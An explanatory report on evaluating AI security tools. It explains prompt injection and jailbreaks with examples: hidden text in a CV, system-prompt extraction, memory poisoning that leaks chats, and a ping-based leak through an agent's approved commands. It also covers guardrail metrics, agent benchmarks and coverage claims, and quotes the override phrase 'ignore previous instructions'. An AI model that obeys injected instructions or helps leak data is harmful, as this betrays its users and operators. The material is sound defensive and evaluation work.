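# Evaluating AI security tools: attack coverage, deployment, latency, and live protection versus testing before release

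## What do AI security tools do, and which attacks are they meant to stop?

AI security tools protect applications built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Companies use these models in customer-service chats, document search, email assistants and programming tools. In many of these applications, outsiders can get text to the model, and attackers exploit this access. Some security tools monitor the live application and block what looks like an attack. Others deliberately attack the application, usually before release, so that its developers can fix the weaknesses first.

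Most AI security tools exist because of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has ranked it the top risk for language-model applications three years in a row, although recorded incidents remain fairly few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

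### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers now prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database cannot run the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equivalent defence. An application combines the developer's instructions (the system prompt) with the user's request and sometimes a document, and the model receives them all as one sequence of tokens. The model then predicts the next token, and nothing in that calculation separates commands from the material it is meant to work on.

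Developers try to add the missing boundary by wrapping each part of the text in role tags, which label it as, for example, the user's words or a tool's output, and by training models to give some roles more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these tags work. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from a model's internal activations. They then applied the classifiers to an ordinary conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the classifiers gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was still 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's, so the style of the text had outweighed its label. The degree of role confusion measured this way also predicted whether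 attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Delimiters, role labels and written warnings to the model are worth having, but they do not form a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). An external security product can lower the odds that an attack gets through or limit the damage when one does, but it does not repair the model either.

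### Injections and jailbreaks in one example

A recruiter might use an AI assistant to summarise job applications (David C uses a similar case). Its system prompt specifies a short, neutral account of each candidate's experience. One applicant adds an instruction to their CV, in white text on a white page, to recommend them for interview. The recruiter sees nothing odd in the file, asks for a summary and gets a glowing recommendation. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in content the model will read, without ever using the application. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its classification of attacks that the victim is often the application's own user.

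In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. For example, the recruiter might tell the assistant to forget about summaries and print its system prompt, and the assistant does so.

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to try to make a model break its own rules. For example, the recruiter might use a role-play about a cruel talk-show host to get the assistant to write insults about a candidate, which its maker trained it to refuse to do.

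Definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking vary. NIST treats jailbreaking as one kind of direct attack. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the two should be kept separate. Developers who take injection to mean jailbreaking tend to dismiss it, since a chatbot that produces forbidden content mostly embarrasses the model's maker. Vendors also define injection in their own ways. Lakera's *Prompt Defense*, the documentation for a leading product, classifies a user's request that a summariser skip the text in brackets as an injection, because it partly overrides the system's instructions. It does not classify "Give me the secret" as one, because whether that request does harm depends on whether the model holds a secret. Two vendors' figures for "prompt injection" may therefore measure different things.

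### What changes when the model has tools

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by sending email, querying a database or running code. Each request to use a tool is a tool call. An assistant that only writes summaries can do little harm beyond writing a misleading one. If it is also connected to the applicant database and the company's mailbox, an attacker can use the white line in the CV to request the other applicants' files. David C's rule of thumb is to assume that an attacker could do as much harm through the agent as with direct access to its tools.

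According to Willison, data theft becomes possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The last is hard to block, because just loading an image from a web address can send data to the address's owner. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns nearly the same list into a design rule. Meta's example of the attack is an email assistant that reads a spam message, follows its instructions, and forwards the contents of the inbox to the spammer. Until someone can detect injections reliably, Meta argues, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a human or some other reliable check should supervise it.

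Vendors say their products also cover other threats, including data leakage, malicious tools and poisoned memory. Data leakage means that the application reveals secrets or personal details, with or without an attacker's help. SC Media reports that sensitive information disclosure ranks second on OWASP's 2026 list. A malicious tool, or a whole server offering tools over the widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP), has descriptions or responses that contain instructions aimed at the agent. Poisoned memory is an injection that an assistant stores and carries into later sessions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses a case in which text from an untrusted document or website entered the "Memories" feature of ChatGPT's Mac app, and the app then sent every later conversation to an attacker's server.

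### Guardrails and red-teaming tools

A guardrail inspects the inputs, outputs or actions of an AI application while it runs, and can block them. Vendors also sell guardrails as AI firewalls, filters or detectors. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI models, sorts them by whether they run before the model, after it, or when it calls a tool. Customers often have to do the blocking themselves. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* describes a typical arrangement, in which the application sends the guardrail a copy of the exchange and gets back a flag. The developer decides beforehand whether a flag should stop the exchange, warn the user or only alert the security team.

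A red-teaming tool tests an AI application for weaknesses, usually before release. It sends the application a set of prepared attacks, with variations, and checks which ones succeed. OWASP's *AI security testing* advises testers to send the attacks through any filters the live system uses, and to repeat each run, since an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. The test produces a list of faults that someone still has to fix.

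One company may sell both testing before deployment and live protection. When the security company Check Point bought Lakera, ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* reported that Lakera offered Lakera Red for testing and Lakera Guard for live protection.

### How a guardrail reaches a verdict

The simplest guardrails use pattern rules, which search text for listed words or for strings of a certain shape. These rules are well suited to detecting data leaks, because one credit-card number looks much like another. They work badly against attacks, because a rule against "ignore previous instructions" misses every rewording, and David C warns that there are infinitely many. A related method measures how improbable a text is as ordinary language. It can detect jailbreaks that consist of near-random strings, but not an injection in plain English.

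Small fine-tuned classifiers are better at catching reworded attacks. A developer further trains a small language model on texts that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless. The classifier scores each new text, and the guardrail flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. Meta's Prompt Guard is a classifier of this kind that looks for possible injections. Lakera also trains detector models, using attacks in more than 100 languages and scripts. A classifier's coverage depends on its training examples, so a new style of attack may score low until the vendor collects samples and retrains the model.

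A third method is to use a large language model as a judge. The developer gives it a written policy, the conversation so far and the proposed answer or action, and asks whether to allow it. Red Hat calls this second model a critic and recommends tuning it to be conservative. A judge can take context into account. In an example from Lakera, a customer asks a support assistant about an order, and the assistant responds with a tool call that would export customer records. The customer's message contains nothing suspicious, so the fault shows only when one compares the call with the task. Lakera's own check may not be a judge, since the company says only that its detector for prompt attacks uses "a variety of methods". But a judge is also a language model, and it has to read the attacker's text. NIST cautions that detection models can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as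 the model they monitor.

Fixed policies on tool calls avoid that difficulty because they don't try to recognise attacks. Ordinary program code compares each call with a list of permitted tools, arguments and recipients, and refuses any call that isn't permitted, whatever prompted it. The most elaborate design of this type is CaMeL, which Red Hat describes. One model receives only the user's trusted request and writes a small program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, converts the untrusted documents into structured data. A special interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and blocks any call that would use untrusted data in a forbidden way. Red Hat cites results in which CaMeL mitigated 67 to 100% of injections on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, though agents completed fewer tasks with it.

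*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, argues that all agent security should rest on enforcement of this kind, with the model treated as an untrusted component. It also describes a case in which the policy itself was wrong. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had mistakenly left the network command "ping" on the approved list. An injection hidden in a code file could use ping to leak passwords and keys, even though the enforcement worked as written. For a general-purpose agent, the right list also changes with every task a user sets, and nobody has a dependable way to derive it from a request in ordinary language.

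### The market in late 2026

Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 products for securing AI agents on 20 November 2026, including 17 guardrails, 16 tools and services for red teaming and evaluation, and 17 gateways and scanners for MCP servers. Larger companies have been buying the specialists, and 28 of the 102 products now have a parent company or have changed owners. Old product names can stay in use after a purchase, as in Check Point's privacy data sheet (2026), which still gives "Lakera Guard" in brackets after the new name, Check Point AI Guardrails. The owners below come from Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, and Check Point's and Meta's own pages match their entries.

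| Guardrail | Owner | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check Point AI Guardrails (formerly Lakera Guard) | Check Point | Commercial; cloud or self-hosted |
| F5 AI Guardrails (formerly CalypsoAI) | F5 | Commercial |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Commercial |
| Guardrails AI | Harvey (purchase announced September 2026) | Open source and commercial |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon | Cloud service |
| Prompt Shields | Microsoft | Cloud service |
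| Model Armor | Google | Cloud service |
| Prompt Guard, Llama Guard, LlamaFirewall | Meta | Open source |

Many products combine methods. Amazon's service filters words and detects prompt attacks, and Meta offers LlamaFirewall to coordinate several protections around one agent. Companies often sell red teaming as part of a larger package, as Lasso Security and Pillar Security do. Free tools can be abandoned. LLM Guard's developers stopped maintaining the open-source set of scanners in July 2026, and Vigil, another of the five open-source guardrails in the directory, has had no new code since January 2024.

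### What a buyer has to find out

Willison is deeply suspicious of vendors who advertise that their guardrails catch "95% of attacks", which he regards as a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the guardrail, an attacker who makes 20 attempts will get one through on average. The catch rate is meaningful only alongside the share of legitimate messages that the guardrail wrongly blocks, since a product that blocked everything would catch every attack.

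Every live check adds some delay and cost to each request, and an agent may make dozens of requests in one task. It also matters where a guardrail is placed, since one that checks only what the user types would have missed the white line in the CV.

Lakera sensibly suggests that prospective customers test its product by running their own attacks and harmless messages through it and measuring its response times. It also suggests that they settle the detection policy for the test with Lakera's experts, which means the vendor helps choose the settings being tested. Agent Security Index checks its listings against vendors' websites and other public sources, which establishes what a product is and who owns it. The directory has no results of its own so far on how well the products work, and all 17 guardrails are marked "Lab: pending".

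## How are detection and false alarms measured?

To measure a guardrail, an evaluator runs it on messages that people have labelled as attacks or as legitimate, then compares its verdicts with the labels. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* does this using a file in which each line holds a text and the correct verdict. In the sample line for prompt injection, which a guardrail should flag, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the agent makes one tool call to fetch the forecast and another to wire 100,000 to someone the user never mentioned.

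Each verdict is one of four kinds. True positives (TP) are attacks that the guardrail flags, and false negatives (FN) are attacks that it misses. False positives (FP) are legitimate items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are legitimate items that it lets through. The common measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of attacks flagged |
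| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of legitimate items flagged |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
| F1 | 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate) | Combined score for precision and detection |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | Share of all verdicts that are correct |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, a type of average that stays close to the lower of the two. If 1% of the items in a test are attacks, a guardrail that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, a precision of 1% and an F1 of about 0.02.

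### How the threshold moves both rates

Suppose a guardrail built on a classifier scores five attacks at 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20, and five legitimate messages at 0.60, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.65, the guardrail catches three attacks and raises no false alarms. At 0.35, it catches four attacks but also flags one legitimate message. At 0.18, it catches all five attacks and flags two legitimate messages.

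Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In this example, the curve runs through 60% detection at 0% false positives, 80% at 20%, and 100% at 40%. A better detector has a curve that climbs faster. Moving the threshold doesn't make the detector better, because it only picks a different point on the same curve.

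Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the ROC-AUC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate message. In the example it is 0.88, because the attack has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible pairs. But the area covers the whole curve, including thresholds that nobody would use because the guardrail would flag 40% of legitimate traffic.

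A detector with a higher ROC-AUC can catch fewer attacks at a low false-positive rate. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained a range of detectors and tested them on data unlike the training data, including a set of 384 harmful prompts and 384 ordinary instructions. On this set, one hybrid detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.78 but caught no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. A much simpler model that weighs word frequencies had a ROC-AUC of 0.67 and caught 11% of attacks at the same false-positive rate.

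Detectors with nearly equal F1 scores can also catch different shares of attacks at the same false-positive rate. Akinrele and Gowda used macro-F1, which averages the F1 for attacks with the F1 for legitimate items. DeBERTa, a fine-tuned classifier, had the highest score at 0.753, and a detector that combined another classifier with hand-written rules scored 0.750. At a 1% false-positive rate, DeBERTa caught 34% of the attacks and the combined detector caught 46%.

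### Comparing guardrails at the same false-positive rate

Suppose one vendor reports 95% detection with 5% false positives, and another reports 85% with 0.5%. These figures don't show which product is better, because the second might detect 95% or more if its threshold were lowered. To compare them fairly, the evaluator adjusts both thresholds until each product flags the same share, say 1%, of a common set of legitimate messages, and then compares the detection rates.

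*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) shows how far the ranking can shift. The audit tested seven decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Developers can use them as fast guardrails. For comparison, Delaunay also tested two ordinary language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-8B, using the probabilities they gave to a one-letter answer. The test set came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompt injections. It had 150 attacks, half to extract a secret and half to hijack the model, and 150 benign queries, half of which contained suspicious-looking words such as "password" or "system prompt".

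| Model | Detection at default threshold (0.5) | False positives at default | Detection at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tev1-0.8B | 11% | 0.7% | 23% |
| Laya-421M | 61% | 1.3% | 61% |
| d1-3B | 57% | 0% | 81% |
| Tev1-4B | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| Nimble-9B | 73% | 0% | 79% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 82% | 0% | 99% |
| Clef-27B | 96% | 0% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (ordinary) | 52% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemma4-8B (ordinary) | 67% | 0% | 97% |

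Tev1-4B has the same underlying model as Qwen3.5-4B, plus special training for decisions. At the default threshold, Tev1-4B detects 73% of attacks and Qwen3.5-4B detects 52%, but at a 1% false-positive rate the gap is only two attacks out of 150. Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B look identical at the default threshold, but their detection rates are 17 points apart when both have a 1% false-positive rate.

Delaunay concludes that the larger decision models do not rank attacks better than the ordinary models. Their main advantage is calibration. Their probabilities are closer to the true frequencies, so about 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 are attacks. This matters to customers who leave the threshold at 0.5, but those who tune it can get nearly the same detection from an ordinary model.

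Tuning cannot help when a guardrail doesn't finish its answer. Delaunay also let Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing before answering, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The model ran out of tokens on 63 of the 300 queries, 59 of which were attacks. The test counted unfinished answers as "benign", so detection stayed at 55% at both settings.

In the matched column, the tuned guardrail may raise only one false alarm, because 1% of 150 is 1.5. Delaunay warns that the threshold then depends on one or two borderline queries. The results also depend on which data the evaluator uses to set the threshold. Akinrele and Gowda chose their main thresholds on a separate validation set and froze them before the final tests, as a customer has to do before going live. But they read the detection rates at 1% false alarms from each test set's own curve, so those figures show what a perfectly placed threshold would have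 achieved.

Comparing two products also requires testing both on the same legitimate messages. Akinrele and Gowda found that, at a 1% false-positive rate, the open-source scanner LLM Guard caught no attacks on a test set whose benign prompts imitate the wording of attacks. It did better than the other detectors they tested on a more conventional set.

### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are usually rare in live traffic, so even a guardrail with a 1% false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an application receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its guardrail has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The guardrail catches 95 attacks and also flags 1% of the 99,900 legitimate prompts, which is 999 false alarms. About 9% of the day's 1,094 alarms are real attacks.

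The general formula, with *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-positive rate and *a* for the share of prompts that are attacks, is:

precision = *d* × *a* / (*d* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*))

Test sets rarely have anything like this mix. Attacks made up half of Delaunay's test set and half of each of the three sets on which Akinrele and Gowda tested how well their detectors generalised. The table compares the same guardrail's results on a balanced test and on the live day.

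| | Balanced test | Live day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Legitimate prompts | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| True alarms | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 10 | 999 |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |

The guardrail performs equally well in both columns, but its F1 drops sharply and its accuracy rises. Accuracy is especially misleading here because a guardrail that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of the day's prompts and would score higher than the real one. The detection rate and the false-positive rate don't change because the first is calculated only from attacks and the second only from legitimate items. An F1 or accuracy figure means little unless the vendor also states the test's mix of attacks and legitimate items, and F1 scores from tests with different mixes are not comparable.

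The mix of attacks and legitimate prompts can also distort the choice of threshold. Akinrele and Gowda's validation set had 108 attacks and 41 legitimate prompts, and they chose the threshold that gave the best macro-F1 on that set. A threshold chosen this way suits traffic in which nearly three-quarters of the prompts are attacks. An ordinary customer-service chat would probably need a much higher threshold.

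In the live example, perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%. The effect of false alarms depends on what the application does with flagged prompts. If it blocks them, it turns away 999 legitimate requests a day. If it only alerts the security team, someone has to review 1,094 alerts to find 95 attacks.

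### What zero false alarms can prove

Seven of the nine models in Delaunay's table raised no false alarms on the 150 benign queries at the default threshold, but their false-positive rates could still be above zero. A guardrail that wrongly flags one benign message in 200 would have a 47% chance of flagging none of the 150.

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible values for the true rate. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests. When a test has produced no false alarms, the lower end is zero. If the trials are independent, the upper end is the rate *p* at which the chance of *n* clean results in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equals 5%. That rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

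For 150 benign queries with no false alarms, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/150, or 2%. Delaunay reports an interval from 0 to 2.4%. The upper end is slightly higher because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three allows 5% at one end. On the live day described above, a rate in this interval could mean anywhere from no false alarms to about 2,400. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, an evaluator would need around 3,000 legitimate messages with no false alarms.

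This rule applies only to independent messages. Three thousand messages generated from 30 templates carry much less information than 3,000 separate ones. The messages also have to resemble the customer's traffic. Delaunay's benign queries were short, and half were deliberately tricky, so the interval does not apply to an application that mostly handles contracts or program code.

Detection rates are uncertain as well. Tev1-4B detected 73% of attacks at the default threshold, with a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 80%, which includes Gemma4-8B's rate of 67%. When Delaunay compared the models attack by attack, only the two Clef models detected significantly more attacks than Gemma4-8B at that threshold.

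### Measuring attacks on agents

Evaluating a guardrail for an agent requires measuring task outcomes as well as counting flagged messages. The model may ignore an injection that the guardrail missed, or it may follow the injection and then fail to carry out the attacker's request. A false alarm can also affect more than the flagged message. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of tool results and the errors are independent, about 7% of tasks with seven tool results will hit at least one false alarm. At 5% per result, about 30% will.

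Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, measured what happens in the whole application. They simulated workspaces for email, banking, travel booking and Slack, and paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases. In a banking case, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while text planted in the data tells it to send as much money as possible to the attacker. Code then checks the accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got any money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations.

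AgentDojo introduced three measures, which later tests have widely adopted.

| Measure | AgentDojo's name | What the evaluator counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task completion without attack | Benign utility | Share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking |
| Task completion under attack | Utility under attack | Share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects |
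| Attack success rate | Targeted attack success rate | Share of attack cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal |

An agent under attack can also fail at both the user's task and the attacker's, so a low attack success rate does not imply that the agent completed the user's task. In AgentDojo with no added defence, Command-R+, a weak model by the standards of 2024, had an attack success rate of only 1%, but it also completed only 25% of the tasks when nobody was attacking. GPT-4o completed 69% and had an attack success rate of 48%. Command-R+ had the lower attack success rate because it often couldn't complete the attacker's task, not because its design was more secure. An attack success rate therefore shows how well a defence works only when compared with the rate for the same agent without that defence.

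A defence can lower the attack success rate by stopping the agent from working. Debenedetti and colleagues added a classifier to GPT-4o that aborted the run whenever it detected an injection in a tool's output, and the attack success rate fell to 8%. With another defence, a tool filter that had the model choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data, the rate was 7.5%. But the classifier had too many false positives, and under attack the agent using it completed 21% of its tasks, compared with 56% with the tool filter and 50% with no defence.

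*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports more extreme cases. It contains 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life, with 560 attack cases. In every task, the agent has to revise its plan as it goes and encounters at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The results below are for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues concentrated on older models like this one because the stock attack was probably in newer models' training data.

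| Defence | Task completion without attack | Task completion under attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (classifier) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| CaMeL (fixed program) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT (plan with later checks) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

No attacks succeeded against CaMeL here, but none would succeed against an agent that did nothing either. CaMeL fixes its program in advance, so it could not handle tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds along the way. Li and colleagues got the same three zeros with all four models they tested it on. ProtectAI's classifier failed because it could not tell the helpful instructions from the malicious ones.

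Prompt Guard 2 shows why evaluators have to measure task completion under attack separately. Without an attack, the defence does not seem to reduce completion. (Completion is seven points higher than with no defence, but that is four tasks out of 60 and may well be chance.) Under attack, completion drops to 21%, because the defence discards the whole tool output when it finds an injection, including any information the agent needed. An attacker who cannot take over such an agent could still stop it from working by planting text that triggers the filter.

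Li and colleagues found the defences ineffective on the newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 too. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models and likewise found that most either greatly reduced task completion or were insecure. Researchers now commonly report attack success and task completion together, as *StepGuard* (2026) does for a guard model that checks tool calls before they run.

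How much legitimate work a defence prevents depends heavily on the tasks. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, compared with all 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn. CaMeL kept most of its usefulness on AgentDojo and lost all of it on AgentDyn. An agent that pays known invoices does work closer to AgentDojo's tasks, while one that shops on unfamiliar websites does work closer to AgentDyn's.

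## How is coverage of attack types assessed?

A detection rate describes only the attacks in the test. A guardrail that catches 95% of the prompt injections users type may catch none that arrive in a tool's description, so a buyer also needs to know which kinds of attack a product covers. Vendors often present claimed coverage as a list of attack categories with a tick beside each one. Measured coverage is a detection rate for each category, based on enough test attacks in that category to support the figure.

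If a guardrail stops all five test attacks in a category, its true block rate could still be as low as 55%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. To support a claim of at least 95%, an evaluator needs 59 attacks without a miss in each category, or 590 across ten categories.

### The OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS

The categories often come from one of two public catalogues. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main risks to applications built on language models, and OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August. After prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure come:

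- excessive agency, where an agent has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs
- supply chain risks
- data and model poisoning
- unbounded consumption, for example when an attacker runs up the victim's computing bill
- misinformation
- hidden context exposure, which includes leaks of the system prompt
- vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the search systems that supply documents to a model
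- improper output handling, where other software trusts the model's output too readily

Several of these are not attacks that a guardrail could block. Excessive agency is mostly a design fault, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's remedy is to give the agent fewer tools and permissions. Misinformation includes mistakes a model makes with no attacker involved.

The ranking is also a poor guide to weighting categories in a coverage score. Votes by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for the rest, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor. The incident data came from 7,714 entries in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. If the ranking had used only incident data, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten and misinformation would have ranked near the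 top. OWASP says prompt injection would have ranked lower because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

OWASP's codes change between editions. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition, so a tick beside "LLM06" is ambiguous without the year. Since December 2025, OWASP has also published a separate list for agents, whose codes begin with ASI.

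The other catalogue is ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. MITRE bases it on real attacks and realistic red-team demonstrations. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. In August 2026 it had 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*. Zenity, a vendor that helped MITRE write the agent entries, describes one technique in which an attacker steals data through an agent's own tools, for example by having the agent send an email.

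Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and that one recent project helped to add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A vendor's mapping to ATLAS can therefore go out of date quickly. ATLAS also grades the evidence behind each technique. For instance, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting. The grade doesn't measure how well any defence works against the attack.

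### Why a mapping does not show that a product stops anything

Vendors need to do little to have a product listed against a risk in OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, an online directory of security products. They submit entries through a form, and OWASP reviews these "for accuracy" but does not mention testing the products. The entries have risk codes but no detection rates, and OWASP says that the directory is not an endorsement.

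NeuralTrust, a security vendor, has three agent-security products there: a firewall for live traffic, an alerting service, and a scanner that checks model files before release. All three have the same nine agent codes, including ASI06, OWASP's category for memory and context poisoning. A scanner that runs before release seems unlikely to stop an email from planting an instruction in an agent's memory months later. Another product, Apex Security AI, has all ten codes from each of OWASP's 2023 and 2025 lists.

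Trend Micro's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* says that the company's platform addresses nine of the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list, and names the components that deal with each. This shows buyers which components are meant to address a risk, but not how often they work.

ATLAS follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Vendors of endpoint detection (software that watches for intruders on computers) have long advertised how much of ATT&CK they cover. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam et al., 2024) examined the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and counted a technique as covered if at least one rule had its label.

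By that count, the products covered between 48% and 55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. When Virkud and colleagues left out rules marked as low or medium risk, which security teams are less likely to act on, coverage fell to about 25%. They also compared rules for 37 specific threats, such as particular malware, and found that vendors labelled the same threats differently. None of the products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Rules for some of these would have caused too many false alarms, and other techniques take place where endpoint software can't detect them, so full coverage wasn't a sensible goal. Virkud and colleagues concluded that ATT&CK coverage is "a poor measure" of what such a product can detect. They did not study AI security tools, but coverage is just as easy to claim for those tools if one rule or one training example is enough to count a technique as covered.

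### Five attack routes

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security vendors and test laboratories, has set out a way to measure coverage instead. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) appeared as a draft on 18 June, and AMTSO's *Documents* page gives 2 September as the date of adoption. Staff of vendors such as Gen Digital and F-Secure contributed to the draft, as did testers from AV-TEST and SecureIQLab. (SecureIQLab has also registered its own test plan with AMTSO, the *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026).)

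The June draft divides attacks into five routes. An email agent, for example, might read a sales team's inbox, search its files, send replies, keep notes between sessions and use a calendar tool from an outside supplier.

- **Direct input:** An employee types a message claiming to be from the IT department and tells the agent to export every contact.
- **Indirect content:** An incoming email contains hidden text that tells the agent to forward the inbox.
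- **Tool supply chain:** The supplier changes the calendar tool's description so that the agent copies email text into each calendar entry, where the supplier can read it.
- **Outbound action:** An email from a lookalike address politely asks for the latest customer list, and the agent sends it. Nothing in the wording is suspicious, and the harm lies in where the list goes.
- **Memory and cross-agent spread:** An email persuades the agent to note that invoices should always be copied to a certain address. The agent follows the note weeks later, or another agent reads it and does the same.

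AMTSO ranks the attack routes by importance and tells testers with limited resources to start with the highest-ranked ones. It considers memory attacks hard to test consistently and suggests limiting cross-agent tests to simple two-agent cases for now.

The routes overlap because direct input and indirect content describe how an attack gets in, while outbound action describes where it does harm. An email that makes the agent send out the contents of the inbox is both indirect content and outbound action. AMTSO acknowledges that attackers can combine routes. A tester therefore has to decide which route each case belongs to before the test, or a vendor could count the same success twice.

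### Which cases and outcomes count

Under AMTSO's rules, the tester first runs the attack against the same agent with the guardrail absent, disabled or set not to intervene. The case normally counts only if this run leads to a harmful action. Otherwise, the tester cannot count it as a miss for the guardrail, though it may still be useful as a harmless control.

Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks, and 60 succeed with the guardrail off. When turned on, the guardrail blocks 45 of those 60, lets 15 through, and flags 5 of the 40 that never worked. The vendor could say that 85% of attacks failed, while a critic could say that the guardrail flagged only 50%. Under AMTSO's rule, it prevented 45 of 60 valid attacks, or 75%.

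An attack can stop working for reasons unrelated to the guardrail. The server meant to receive the stolen data might be down, or an update might have made the model more resistant. AMTSO therefore recommends checking that the attack works on the unprotected agent before and after the main test. It also allows testers to simulate the attacker's server, provided they can confirm that the data would have reached it.

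Random variation is harder to handle, because a model can respond differently to the same attack each time. An attack that works in 30% of runs has a 70% chance of failing in a single baseline run, and the tester would then discard a real threat. With five runs, the chance of at least one success is 83%. AMTSO asks for repeated runs where randomness matters but lets the tester choose how many.

The rule also means that the result applies to only one model. If a company switches its agent to a model that is easier to fool, attacks the tester excluded may become valid, and nobody will know how the guardrail handles them. Keeping the excluded attacks and rerunning them whenever the model changes would fix this.

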